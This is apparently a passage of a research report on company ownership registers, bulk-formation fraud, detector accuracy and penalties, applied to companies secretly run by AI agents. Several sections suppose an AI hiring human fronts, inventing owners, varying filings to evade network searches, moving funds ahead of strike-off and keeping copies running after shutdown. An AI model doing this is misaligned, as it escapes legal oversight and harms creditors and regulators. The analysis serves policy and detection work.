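The owner with the second-largest number of companies was the managing director of Duport, a formation agent that Companies House had authorized to file electronically. He controlled 997 companies, most of them dormant. Global Witness thought they were probably shelf companies for sale, which Duport openly advertised. Duport said it registered about 10,000 new companies a year, at prices from £14. In a graph, a lawful business like this looks very much like a criminal who forms companies in bulk.

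### Documented cases of mass formation

The cloned restaurant companies that joined the UK register in early 2024 are an example of criminals forming companies in bulk. Companies House's *Our new powers in action* (2025) counted 786 suspected clones formed between December 2023 and February 2024, many with names that differed from the real restaurant's by a single character. The registrar removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments.

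The pattern became public because Graham Barrow, a fraud expert, collected the data and gave them to BBC News, which published *Heston Blumenthal restaurant among those targeted in cloning scam*. Reporters then traced Steven, a junior chef listed on the register as a director of 39 restaurants. He had received dozens of letters from Companies House and had no idea why. A search for people with too many companies would have found him at once, but he was a victim of the scheme.

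Fraudsters copy addresses as well as names. The chef Alexis Gauthier discovered a clone of his restaurant when a bank wrote to the clone at his address.

Other bursts came from formation agents who did not check their clients. On January 29, 2026, the High Court in London shut down three connected firms that had served more than 11,000 UK companies, mostly for clients in China. The Insolvency Service's *UK business factory linked to registration of thousands of companies* describes one address in South Croydon with more than 8,500 companies, where uncollected mail had piled up to the letterbox. The firms had not registered for anti-money-laundering supervision, and Companies House has taken action against more than half of their client companies. The head of intelligence at Companies House said, though, that most agents provide legitimate services.

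In a similar case, two firms used one London apartment as the registered office of 2,873 companies. Sovereign Group's *UK Insolvency Service continues crackdown on firms exploiting Companies House register* reports that one man controlled both firms, though he denied knowing about them. Searching the register could have revealed that the companies shared an address, but it would not have identified the man because the register did not name him. Other records identified him as the apartment's leaseholder, and investigators found that clients had paid their fees into personal or third-party bank accounts in China.

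In a wider crackdown, officers visited 11 addresses where 30 high-risk agents operated and found no real business activity. Bennett's *11,500 UK companies struck off Companies House register after crackdown* mentions one agent that had put between 4,000 and 5,000 businesses at a single London address, although they were based elsewhere in the UK or abroad.

The closest parallel to an AI that hires human fronts in bulk is "mini umbrella company" fraud. An umbrella company employs temporary workers on behalf of agencies. In this tax fraud, criminals set up many tiny umbrella companies, claim tax relief meant for small employers, and close the companies without paying the correct tax. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes how UK investigators found one group of these companies while analyzing bulk data on directors who live abroad. They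 noticed many Filipino directors whose companies shared the same registered offices. They then produced a monthly list of suspect companies and the links between them.

The companies in that group had similar names and postcodes. Their first directors and owners were British, and people living in the Philippines later replaced them. One British owner signed the formation papers for money and appeared on the register as the owner of nine companies. Someone then replaced this owner without saying so. Human organizers left these traces, but an AI that paid people to own companies on paper might well leave the same ones.

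### How accurate are the detectors?

Several research teams have trained software to find suspicious companies. Their results look impressive but depend heavily on which companies the software had to tell apart.

Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, analyzed more than 3 million firms in nine European countries. They measured how unusually complex each firm's ownership was, whether it had links to high-risk countries, and whether its beneficial owners were impossible to identify. They compared these measures with lists of sanctions and police or court actions. Their models correctly detected 81 percent of the sanctioned companies and 70 percent of those that had faced enforcement. These percentages do not show how many ordinary firms the models also flagged. The researchers warn that complexity alone does not make a company risky,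 because firms in industries such as mining, oil and pharmaceuticals often have several layers of holding companies for business reasons.

The highest accuracy comes from a much smaller sample. Tiwari (2021), in *Money Laundering*, a doctoral thesis, started with 208 UK companies that Transparency International UK had connected with laundering cases. Tiwari added 205 other companies of similar size or age and assumed they were clean. The method has two stages:

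1. Graph software scores each company on how similar it is to others, which cluster it belongs to, and how many paths between other nodes run through it.
2. A decision tree, which sorts companies through a series of yes-or-no questions, learns from 320 companies which scores go with laundering. Tiwari then tests it on the other 93.

The published version, *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies* (2025), reports accuracy of 88.17 to 97.85 percent. On 93 test companies, that would be 82 to 91 correct classifications.

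This is a good result on a list where half the companies are known to be criminal, but the share in a real register is far lower. If the same software wrongly flagged 2 percent of the ordinary companies in a register of 5 million, that would be about 100,000 companies.

The Dutch study is more useful here because it covered nearly the whole country. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues looked for people acting as nominee directors without the license Dutch law requires. They started with 1.9 million companies and 36,543 directors who held at least three positions. They described each director with 48 indicators, such as the number of companies managed, how many of these shared an address, and whether the owners were foreign.

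The software then found the 100 directors most similar to each of 909 licensed ones. The researchers flagged the 2,944 unlicensed directors who were on at least three of these lists and checked a random sample of 100 by hand, using websites, LinkedIn profiles and court cases. Eleven of the 100 were probably offering illegal services.

The researchers used a second method to look for directors that the first had missed, and estimated that 402 illegal providers were managing about 2,400 companies. The margin of error was wide, from 212 to 668 providers. They had deliberately flagged too many people so that they would miss as few as possible, and about nine in ten of those the software flagged were innocent or impossible to classify. Even so, without the software they would have had to check about 11 times as many directors to get an equally good estimate.

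All these detectors learned from known examples. Open Ownership suggests registrars could train software on declarations they have already flagged, have staff review the results, and feed those decisions back into the model. Nobody could do this yet for companies secretly run by AI, because there is no set of confirmed cases. A registrar could only look for companies that resemble those used in human fraud and hope that AI systems behave the same way.

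### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose someone built a detector anyway. All the numbers in this example are invented. A register holds 5 million companies, and 500 of them are secretly run by an AI behind a front or an invented owner. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others:

0.90 × 500 = 450 correct flags

0.01 × 4,999,500 = 49,995 wrong flags

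450 ÷ (450 + 49,995) = 0.9 percent

Investigators would have to examine about 112 companies for each AI-run company they found. The detector is good, but AI-run companies are so rare that it would wrongly flag far more ordinary companies than it would correctly flag AI-run ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Checking flagged companies against a second source of data can remove many false flags. Suppose the companies' banks look for accounts that the named owner never seems to use, and this check correctly picks out 80 percent of the flagged AI-run companies and wrongly picks out 2 percent of the others. That would leave 360 AI-run companies and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so roughly one flag in four would be correct. But investigators would now miss 140 of the 500 AI-run companies instead of 50.

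That improvement depends on the two sources having different errors. Many of the wrongly flagged companies would probably be shelf companies and other dormant businesses at formation agents' addresses, and their owners may rarely use a bank account either. If the bank check wrongly picked out 20 percent of the flagged companies instead of 2 percent, the improvement would be much smaller.

| Data used | AI-run companies flagged | Other companies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
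|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 450 | 49,995 | 0.9% |
| Register and bank, different mistakes | 360 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Register and bank, similar mistakes | 360 | 9,999 | 3.5% |

Tax authorities already narrow down flagged cases in this way. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that in Bulgaria, simple rules mark about 15,000 tax returns a month as high-risk. Officials narrow these down to 500, and audits find that about 100 of the taxpayers took part in fraud. The paper also tests whether software could choose better. Of the 50 taxpayers the software named in one test, 40 later appeared on the authority's own list of risky taxpayers. When it named 500, it found more than 120, and when it named 2,000, only slightly more than 140. An agency with few investigators would do best to check only the names such software ranks highest.

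Denmark's company registrar and tax agency have jointly developed a model that uses ownership data to flag companies at risk of VAT fraud. Ownership data can also be combined with records of public contracts. Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023), in *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, studied two corruption cases in Mexico. They used data on owners and managers to sort shell companies into connected groups, then used contract data to see which public bodies had bought from each group.

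An investigation is easier when it starts from one known company. If police know that an AI runs Acorn through a front, they can look first at Birch, which has the same owner, instead of searching 5 million companies. The chance that Birch is also AI-run is far higher than 1 in 10,000. Following such links would also help regulators if, as some fear, thousands of AI-run companies might pass assets around to escape them, provided the companies shared owners, addresses or bank accounts.

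### What the patterns cannot show

A burst of nearly identical filings suggests that someone automated the paperwork. Shared owners and addresses suggest that one person or group controls several companies. An unknown person listed as the owner of hundreds of companies is probably a nominee or a victim. None of this shows who makes the companies' decisions. Someone can use a simple script to form 500 companies in a week and then run them personally, and an AI agent can run a company that a lawyer formed by hand.

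Automated formation is also becoming an ordinary service. Many of the US companies that doola forms for users of AI agents may share a registered agent and use similar paperwork, but their owners could be real people who sell candles or write software. A detector that treated these similarities as evidence of AI control would mostly flag doola's customers.

A single AI-run company might produce no pattern. If Dana owns one company, gives her own address and lets an AI make every decision, she looks like any other small business owner in the graph. So does Leo if an AI hires him to own one company. The Dutch researchers excluded directors with only one or two positions because, from public data, they could hardly distinguish a nominee with one client from a freelancer. About half of the directors with more than 30 companies had a license to act as nominees, but only about 1 in 100 of those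 with three companies did.

More computing power does not solve this if the necessary link is missing. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) examined whether software could reconstruct hidden owners in leaked offshore records. A shell company in those records might have an address, two directors and a formation agent, while its true owner appears only in a single ownership link. If that link is hidden, software can recover it from the network only when another chain of links connects the owner to the company. In the toy register, no analysis could identify Fir's owner, because nothing else in the graph leads to them. It also could not show whether the register had failed to record Fir's owner or Fir had no human owner.

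An AI that knew about these searches could easily avoid some of them by varying the companies' names and spreading the filings over a year. Using a separate address and front for each company would cost more. Identity checks make network searches more useful because an AI that can't invent 100 owners has to pay real people. It might save money by using each of them several times. If it paid 100 people to own one company each, the register would show 100 small businesses, and investigators would need bank records to see that the same account was paying all the owners.

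## Whether ownership disclosure changes illicit behaviour

When EU lawmakers opened the registers in 2018, they hoped disclosure would deter people from setting up hidden networks, leaving investigators with fewer to untangle. The argument is that a name on file makes it easier to connect a crime with the person behind it, so some people will decide the crime is not worth the risk.

Suppose a corrupt official wants to put stolen money into a London apartment. Owning it secretly is worth £200,000 to him, and exposure would cost him £1 million. If he thinks the chance of exposure is 10 percent, his expected loss is £100,000, so he buys the apartment through an offshore company. If a new register raises his estimate to 30 percent, his expected loss is £300,000, and he is better off not buying.

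Victor could also respond in other ways, and each would look different in the data:

- If people like him stop, purchases through secretive companies fall and nothing similar rises elsewhere.
- If they move, those purchases fall, but similar ones rise in another country, another kind of asset or another legal form.
- If they hide better, purchases may not fall at all, but more companies name a nominee, a trust or nobody.

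Researchers cannot count illicit purchases directly, so they count purchases made through arrangements that criminals probably use more than other people do, such as companies from tax havens. Honest buyers who only wanted privacy can therefore account for part of a fall in these purchases.

### Property buyers in the United States

Some of the most careful studies are about property, which lets a criminal store a large sum in a single purchase. In January 2016, FinCEN announced orders requiring title insurance companies to tell it who owned any company that bought a home without a mortgage for at least $3 million in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami-Dade County. FinCEN later expanded the orders to cover 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

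In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) tested whether the orders deterred buyers. They analyzed about 22 million home sales in 289 counties from 2015 to 2019. They compared the change in companies' cash purchases in 18 counties under the orders with the change in counties that the orders did not yet cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the orders.

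The researchers found no detectable effect from the orders. Their main estimate is a fall of roughly 4 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 18 percent to a rise of 12 percent. Purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not affect, fell by about as much. They also ran 144 versions of the analysis, and only four gave a statistically significant result.

Buyers do not seem to have dodged the orders either. Some buyers in New York pay just under a threshold to avoid a property tax, but the researchers found no similar cluster of prices below the reporting threshold. They also found no shift toward trusts, which the orders exempted.

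In 2018, two other researchers had reached a very different conclusion, reporting that companies' cash purchases fell by about 70 percent. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Ownership transparency works* (2019) called the effects dramatic. Collin and colleagues, who used the same underlying data, think the 2018 study probably misidentified which buyers were companies.

The researchers' result has two possible explanations. Illicit purchases may be too small a share of the market to show up, and the wide margin of error is consistent with this. The researchers think weak enforcement is more likely. Title insurers may have complied only partly, and nobody had publicly linked a seized property or a criminal investigation to the data. If so, the chance of exposure would hardly have changed for someone like Victor.

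### Offshore owners of UK property

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the UK government revived a plan to require foreign companies that own UK property to name their beneficial owners. The Register of Overseas Entities opened to the public that August.

*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compares purchases in England and Wales by companies from 53 tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign jurisdictions. Its main analysis covers 134 jurisdictions in total. Both groups had to disclose their owners, but the researchers reasoned that companies from havens had more secrecy to lose.

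Purchases from havens fell after the announcement. Each month, companies from the average haven bought 3.6 fewer properties than the comparison predicts, worth about £4.8 million. Across all havens, the fall totals £5.6 billion up to the end of 2023. However, Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands account for about 80 percent of the value of purchases, and without them the estimated fall is only £550 million. The evidence that purchases fell is therefore better than the evidence on how much they fell.

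People who already owned property mostly kept it. The number of properties held through havens fell by only about 5 percent relative to the comparison group. House prices did not fall measurably in the areas where offshore owners were most common.

Sanctions against Russia are the main rival explanation, since they began in the same month. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis, removing the havens most popular with Russians one by one. For most outcomes, the result remained statistically significant until they had removed 10 to 13 havens. Purchases also kept falling after August 2022, when sanctions had been in force for months. Russian buyers therefore probably do not account for the whole fall, though they may account for some of the early decline.

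The study offers less evidence on where the money went. The researchers found no strong evidence that UK companies with warning signs, such as an address shared with many others, bought more property in the areas offshore buyers had favored. Money that went to another country would not appear in their data, and they suggest that some Russian investors may have preferred Dubai.

There is clearer evidence that owners found better ways to hide. Among haven companies that filed ownership information, 73 percent named a natural person or a UK company at the end of the chain, compared with 66 percent of companies from elsewhere. Excluding likely nominees lowers these figures to 42 percent and 65 percent. The test for nominees is crude because it treats anyone with an address in a haven as a suspected nominee, including a real owner who lives in Jersey. But the gap between the two groups is large,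 even though a regulated firm had to check each owner's identity.

Some owners did not need a nominee because, when a trust stands behind a company, the register discloses the names of the people who set up the trust or benefit from it only to the tax authority. This may help explain why so few owners sold.

### Does it matter who can read the register?

Collin and colleagues argue that the UK policy worked better than the US one partly because the UK register is public. They say they cannot test this directly, and the two policies also differ in other ways.

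| | US property orders | UK overseas register |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the owner | The title insurance company | The company that owns the property |
| Who can read the report | FinCEN, which rarely shares it | Anyone, apart from details about trusts |
| Where it applies | 22 counties, for cash purchases of homes | The whole country, for all kinds of property |
| What a buyer loses by not reporting | Nothing automatic | Legal title to the property |

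The last row may matter as much as publicity, because even if Victor does not fear journalists, he would want to legally own what he paid for.

Better evidence on the effect of making registers public comes from the EU, where countries opened their registers at different times and some kept them private. *Ownership Transparency and Cross-Border Investment* (Amberger, Wilde and Wu, 2023) compared foreign investment in countries that had introduced a register between 2016 and 2019 with investment in countries that had not yet done so. After a register began, investment from financial havens outside the EU fell by 15.2 percent, while investment from other non-EU countries did not fall.

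Public registers accounted for the decline, while private ones had no clear effect. If that is right, FinCEN's company database, which is private, might have deterred few people even before the exemptions. But governments chose whether to publish their registers, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced their rules.

Some of the money seems to have belonged to people inside the EU. Amberger and colleagues found that after registers began, companies based outside the EU acquired fewer EU companies, but only if the buyer's ultimate owner lived in the EU. These owners had been sending money to a foreign company and investing it back home, a practice called round-tripping that can conceal who owns an asset.

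Some of the investment stayed in the EU. It fell mainly in EU countries with favorable tax regimes, such as Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta, and rose in the rest. Another study, *Hide-seek-hide* (Janský, Palanská and Palanský, 2024), examined cross-border assets from 2011 to 2019 and found that investors responded to greater transparency by shifting assets to places that remained secretive. Its measure covers financial secrecy in general, so it does not isolate the effect of ownership registers. UK property may itself once have been such a secretive place. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate that up to $45 billion flowed into it through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016, as people tried to avoid new rules on reporting bank accounts to foreign tax authorities.

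Investment can also fall without a fall in crime. Open Ownership's *Research Symposium Synthesis Report* describes a study presented in February 2026 that found a similar decline in money from havens outside the EU. Its presenter argued that most of the missing investors may have been legitimate. The published version of the EU study, *Cross-border Investment, Deterrence, and Compliance Effects of Ownership Transparency* (Amberger, Wilde and Wu, 2025), adds that some of the actors it examined appear less likely to comply with the rules. Together, these effects would be the worst combination for a register, because honest investors would go elsewhere while criminals stayed and filed false information or none at all.

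### Luxembourg and other before-and-after figures

The evidence from Luxembourg is weaker. The country opened its public register in 2019. In 2020, according to Transparency International EU, company deletions rose sharply and exceeded new formations for the first time in the country's history. Campaigners saw this as a sign of how much secrecy the country had allowed.

Some of the deletions may have had other causes, however. The pandemic closed businesses in 2020 and probably discouraged people from starting new ones. New EU rules against tax avoidance were making some holding companies less useful. Some owners of dormant companies may have closed them to avoid another filing, and the registrar may have removed defunct companies. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the deletions would have happened anyway.

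Deterrence is still a plausible explanation, because Amberger and colleagues used a comparison group and found the largest falls in investment in a set of countries that includes Luxembourg. But even a company that closed because of the register may have had an owner who only wanted to keep their wealth private. An owner with more to hide could have formed a new company elsewhere.

Money launderers had often used Scottish limited partnerships. Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide* reports that new registrations of these partnerships fell by more than 70 percent when the UK began to require them to report their beneficial owners. The wider economy is a less likely explanation for a sudden fall in one legal form than for Luxembourg's figures. But we would also expect this fall if people switched to another legal form that did not have to report, so the figure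 alone cannot show whether illicit activity stopped or moved.

### Public contracts and taxes

Ownership data might affect behaviour more when a government uses them to make decisions. If a ministry checks who owns each bidder for a contract, an official who secretly owns one of them risks losing the contract as well as being embarrassed.

Chile is the best example in the recent research. Open Ownership reports that conflicts of interest in government tenders fell after Chile began to use ownership data in state contracting. Chile also improved its analysis and ran a public information campaign at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the ownership data alone.

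Even a clear change in bidding can be hard to interpret. If five companies used to compete for each contract and only three do now, one person may have owned two of the five and stopped submitting sham bids through them. Or the ministry may have written stricter requirements that drove honest bidders away. Open Ownership's *Measuring the impact of beneficial ownership transparency in public procurement* advises researchers to also consider the system around the register. A register may achieve little where the government is otherwise closed, and more where people can combine it with data on contracts.

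More evidence may come from newer reforms. According to Open Ownership's *Protecting public money*, Kenya's procurement regulator can now see the ownership register, the Philippines opened a procurement register in late 2025, and Zambia requires certified ownership information from every bidder. It is too early to say whether these rule changes have affected who bids.

In 2015, Ecuador used ownership data to apply a tax rate 3 percentage points higher to companies owned by entities in tax havens. The number of such companies then fell by about 30 percent, while domestic corporation tax earnings rose by about 17 percent, according to research that Open Ownership summarizes. The tax gave owners a reason to change their behavior, and disclosure helped the government work out who owed it. The result shows that a register can make another policy work, but not that a register would have had the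 same effect alone. Some owners may have replaced a haven company with a local nominee.

Research on whether ownership disclosure changes illicit behaviour is still uncommon. Open Ownership's *From reform to results* notes that most governments did not invest in finding out what their reforms achieved, and the organisation's symposium report describes the evidence as "comparatively narrow and Eurocentric".

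### Help for investigators

A register can help the police even if it deters nobody. Many successful investigations are not evidence of deterrence, because a register that deterred every criminal would contain none for the police to find.

According to Transparency International's *Out in the open*, the prime minister in the Czech case mentioned earlier held an interest in the company through two trust funds, and this discovery pointed to a conflict of interest. Collin and colleagues report that journalists have used the UK's overseas register for dozens of stories, some about property belonging to sanctioned oligarchs.

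Police and tax officials can also use other countries' public registers. Many financial crimes cross borders, and a formal request for help from a foreign government can take a long time, as Open Ownership's *Making central beneficial ownership registers public* explains. Looking up a company in a public register takes minutes. Foreign officials lose this advantage when a country closes its register to the public, unless its authorities answer requests quickly.

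Open Ownership's *Beneficial Ownership Transparency Evidence Centre* contains about 125 studies and examples dating from 2015 to 2026. It is useful for learning how people use the data, but Open Ownership set out to gather examples of reforms that led to results, so the collection cannot show how often investigators searched a register and found a blank entry or a false name.

Official figures are scarcer. As of mid-2019, 37 percent of the purchases reported under the US property orders involved someone who was also the subject of a suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects money laundering. Collin and colleagues warn against reading this as a crime rate. US banks may file such reports to protect themselves, and a large cash purchase by a company is the sort of transaction that prompts one. The figure suggests that the orders covered deals banks already found suspicious,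 but it does not show that FinCEN learned anything new.

According to Open Ownership, the UK government estimated that the information in its ownership register is worth about £4,400 a year to each private organization that uses it and about £2,600 a year to each public sector user. These estimates support the claim that people find the data useful, but they don't measure its effect on illicit behaviour, because they include the time banks save on routine customer checks as well as the data's value to detectives.

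None of these sources shows how many cases would have failed without a register. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar investigations with and without access to the data. The EU offers an approximate natural experiment, because only some countries closed their registers after the 2022 ruling.

### What might carry over to companies run by AI

No study has tested how disclosure affects AI-run companies, so what follows is inference from how it affects people.

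An owner who delegates decisions to an AI should respond much as Victor does. If Dana uses her company to evade tax, a public register might make her reconsider, whether or not an AI keeps the accounts. But it would not discourage her from handing the business over to an AI, because the register would not reveal that.

A paid front also risks losing money if he is exposed. Suppose exposure would cost Leo £50,000 and he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of it. His expected loss is £5,000, so an AI would have to pay him more than that. If stricter checks and a public register raised the chance to 30 percent, his price would rise to £15,000. Some AI-run businesses could not afford this, but a profitable one could. Disclosure would therefore make fronts more expensive but not necessarily unavailable, and it would not deter a front who did not understand the risk or thought he was in charge.

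The AI itself is the hardest to deter. The studies suggest that publicity works because people worry about their reputations, their money and the police. An AI acting without human instruction may not care about any of these, which is why LoPucki expected companies without humans to be harder to deter. It might still avoid exposure if losing its bank account or company would interfere with its goals. But that would give it a reason to move or hide rather than stop, and it could probably do either more easily than Victor.

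An AI system that its developers had successfully trained to obey the law might file accurate ownership information even if nobody would ever check it. Raising the chance of exposure would make little difference to such a system, because its accuracy would result from its training.

If an AI does not respond to exposure, a register can still help people detect its company and can affect whether humans agree to work for it. Researchers could test the effect on recruitment now by advertising the same nominee job to two groups, telling only one that their names would appear on a public register, and comparing how many people accept and how much pay they ask for. As in the shell-company email experiments, nobody would have to form a company.

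## What penalties can reach when no human makes the decisions

Some penalties work even if they deter nobody. A company that loses its bank account can't pay its suppliers, whether or not the AI running it cared about the risk. Ownership laws allow such penalties, but they also rely heavily on fines and prison, which assume that a person is responsible.

### What the law provides

The Corporate Transparency Act makes it illegal to willfully give FinCEN false ownership information or willfully fail to report. According to govinfo's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, the civil penalty is up to $500 for each day the violation continues, so a year's delay could cost $182,500. A conviction can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The August 2026 rule left these penalties unchanged, as Resnikoff and colleagues note, but only foreign companies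 can now incur them for failing to report.

The Act defines "willfully" as "the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". Leo would meet this definition if he signed a form he knew was false. If an AI invented an owner and no human knew, prosecutors would struggle to say who had intentionally violated the law. They could charge the company, but courts usually work out what a company knew from what its employees and agents knew.

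The basic UK offense is easier to prove. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a person commits it by giving the registrar, "without reasonable excuse", a document that is false in an important respect. If a company commits the offense, any officer in default is guilty too, so a human director could face a fine for a form that an AI filled in.

Companies House can also impose a penalty without going to court. The guidance from Companies House (2024) sets the amounts, from £250 for a first minor offense to £2,000 for a fourth very serious one. The registrar must send a warning first, and there is no penalty if the recipient complies within 28 days.

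UK law also lets a company freeze the shares of someone who ignores its questions about ownership. After a month's warning, the company can issue a restrictions notice, which stops the person from voting the shares, transferring them or receiving dividends. But the *Companies Act 2006* leaves the company to decide whether to issue the notice, so in an AI-run company the AI would decide. It could even use this power against Leo if he stopped answering its messages.

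German law makes shareholders pay if they let an ineligible person manage their company. This rule might apply to an owner who delegates management to software, but a court would have to decide whether it does. The money would go to the company, so it would help the company's victims only indirectly.

| Target | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Up to $500 a day; up to $10,000 and two years in prison | Penalty of up to £2,000; prosecution; disqualification as a director; frozen shares |
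| The company | The same fines | The same penalty; prosecution; striking off; winding up by a court |
| Its access to services | A bank can refuse or close an account | The registrar can refuse to register the company; a bank can refuse or close an account |

### How often authorities use these powers

Most UK enforcement consists of correcting the register. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) says that the registrar addressed problems at about 158,000 companies in the year to March 2026. Far fewer companies faced an investigation or closure:

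- 920 companies entered the fast route to strike-off, which is for companies registered on a false basis.
- Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals to the Insolvency Service in 231 cases, which led to 19 investigations.
- Five active companies that Companies House had referred were shut down in the public interest.

Small fines have had little effect so far. Companies House tested its new penalties on companies that repeatedly failed to file their annual confirmation statement. Its *Second progress report on the implementation and operation* (2025) records 192 penalty notices by March 2025, after which 48 companies had complied and 12 had paid. The registrar would need to issue far more penalties to deal with everyone who breaks the ownership rules, since 183,000 people with significant control were in default of the identity requirements in May 2026, according to Spotlight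 on Corruption.

Prosecutors mostly pursue late paperwork. MLex's *Hundreds of directors prosecuted over filing issues, says UK's Companies House* (2026) reports that courts disqualified 23 directors in the first half of 2026 and fined them a total of £17,800, or about £770 each. Macfarlanes' *Companies House is ramping up prosecutions for late accounts* links the crackdown to new powers and nearly 500 extra staff.

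Prosecutions for false information have been much rarer. Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018) describes Kevin Brewer, whom Companies House believed to be the first director prosecuted for a false filing, although the offense had been in force since 2009. Brewer had formed a company called John Vincent Cable Services Ltd, using the name of a former Business Secretary. He pleaded guilty and had to pay £1,602 in fines and £10,400 in costs, according to Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce's *Not Such a Cleverly Clogs Ltd*.

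Restrictions on property may work better than fines. An overseas company that fails to register its owners cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against its UK property. By March 2026, Companies House had issued 445 penalties for failing to register, averaging about £52,000, but it had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. It had paused new penalties because many addresses were wrong and some of the companies no longer existed. The number of registered overseas companies still rose from 30,400 to 33,140 in about a year, while Companies House issued almost no new penalties for failing to register. Some of that increase may have come from new buyers, who also have to register.

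FinCEN does not appear to have published figures for penalties under the Corporate Transparency Act.

### Knobel's argument and the reply

In ACAMS Today, Knobel argues that deterrence theory does not apply to AI agents. An AI agent that formed a company to sell drugs could not go to prison, and a longer sentence or a larger fine might not change its decision.

Knobel also worries about victims. Suppose an AI runs Larch Ltd, which owes a customer £50,000 but has only £8,000. Because Larch has limited liability, the customer can normally recover only the £8,000. A court may make directors or beneficial owners pay a company's debts if they acted illegally, but a company without humans has nobody the court could order to pay, and an AI could form hundreds of such companies. Knobel thinks it would also be hard to hold liable someone who had only told an AI to "create a business to make money".

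The difference for victims may often be small, because human-owned companies also leave debts unpaid. If Dana owned Larch and had acted lawfully, the customer would still get no more than £8,000. The difference is greater when a company commits fraud, because victims then most need to sue the people behind it.

The reply to Knobel's point about deterrence is that courts and banks can act against the company directly. A bank can freeze its account, a landlord can end its lease if it stops paying rent, and a court can wind it up, all without finding the person in charge or changing the AI's behavior. The High Court recently closed five companies that had no genuine business and had filed false accounts, one claiming a turnover of £642 million. According to Companies House, they had failed to cooperate with investigators or provide proper records. An AI-run company that ignored investigators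 could presumably be closed too.

This reply is strongest for a company with a bank account, a lease and customers who need written contracts. A court would find it harder to seize cryptocurrency if only the AI had the key.

| Case | Fines and prison | Striking off or winding up | Loss of a bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating owner | The owner can be punished, but a truthful filing breaks no ownership rule | The owner loses the business | The owner can deal with the bank in person |
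| Human front | The front can be punished, but the AI can hire another | Ends the company but not the AI's activity | Stops payments until the AI finds another account |
| False identity | Nobody to punish, unless a human helped | The false application is itself a ground in the UK | Likely once the bank finds that its customer does not exist |
| No human owner | Only hired managers, or a founder who broke the law before leaving | Ends the company but not the AI's activity | Likely if the bank asks who owns the company |

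Authorities can strike off any of the four kinds of company, and banks can close their accounts. But ownership law does not prohibit delegating to an AI, so if the owner files truthfully, the authorities need another reason to act, such as fraud or unpaid tax.

### From a bank's report to dissolution

Suppose Larch named Leo as its only director and owner when it was formed. Leo passed his identity check, but his contract says he holds the shares for a foreign company. Under UK law he is therefore a nominee, and the application was false. Larch's bank obtains the contract. If everyone acts as quickly as possible, the case might proceed like this:

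1. **Day 1:** The bank reports the discrepancy to Companies House and restricts Larch's account, which holds £40,000. Companies House orders Larch to prove who owns it and allows 14 days for a reply.
2. **Day 15:** Larch has not replied, because the AI has no human owner to name. The registrar now has reasonable cause to believe that the application was false, and publishes a notice that it will strike Larch off.
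3. **Day 43:** The 28-day notice period has ended, and the registrar strikes Larch off.
4. **About day 50:** A second notice appears and Larch legally ceases to exist.

Real cases would probably take longer, because staff have to examine the evidence and Larch could object. Even this timetable was impossible before March 18, 2025, when the fast route became available, according to Gateley's *Registrar's extended powers to strike off companies*. The ordinary route is for companies that seem to have stopped trading. The official guidance *Dissolved companies* says that route takes about six months, including a three-month notice period that the law has since cut to two. The AI could have delayed it by answering the registrar's letters to say that Larch was still in business.

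Larch's £40,000 goes to the Crown, along with any payments that arrive later, as *Strike off your limited company from the Companies Register* explains. This could leave Larch's customers worse off, so anyone it owes money should object before it is struck off. They can also ask a court to wind the company up, which the *Companies Act 2006* allows even after strike-off. In a winding-up, a liquidator collects the company's assets and pays its creditors first. If the bank had reported the discrepancy without restricting the account, the AI would have had about seven weeks to move the money and would have learned from the public notice that it needed to hurry.

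Leo remains liable for anything he did as a director. He could face a penalty or prosecution, and a court might disqualify him from running other companies.

None of these penalties applies to the software. If Larch owned the AI system and the computers it ran on, as in Bayern's design, they would pass to the Crown with the company's other property. Officials could then turn the computers off, but a copy of the AI might still be running elsewhere. If Larch rented the AI from a commercial provider, the provider would probably close the account when the payments stopped, unless the AI had another way to pay.

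### Forming another company

An AI that survived Larch's dissolution could form another company. *Register your company*, the UK government's guide, says registration costs £100 and usually takes less than 24 hours. Since February 2026, Companies House has charged £156 for same-day registration through software. Knobel notes that forming a company in Estonia can take less than two hours.

| | Forming a UK company | Removing a UK company |
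|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually within 24 hours | About five weeks from the first notice on the fast route; about six months on the ordinary one |
| Number, April to June 2026 | 192,287 | 67,815 by compulsory strike-off |

These totals come from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026). Nearly all the compulsory removals used the ordinary route. In the same three months, only 183 companies received a first notice on the fast route, about one for every 1,050 companies formed. Most new companies are lawful and need no such notice, but the low number suggests that Companies House could not yet use the fast route against false companies formed in bulk. It also had a large backlog, with 438,990 companies in the course of dissolution at the end of March, according to its *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* (2026).

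The cost of removal is harder to estimate because much of it is staff time. Brewer's case gives some idea of what a prosecution costs. He paid £10,400 in costs, which would cover the fees for 104 new companies today.

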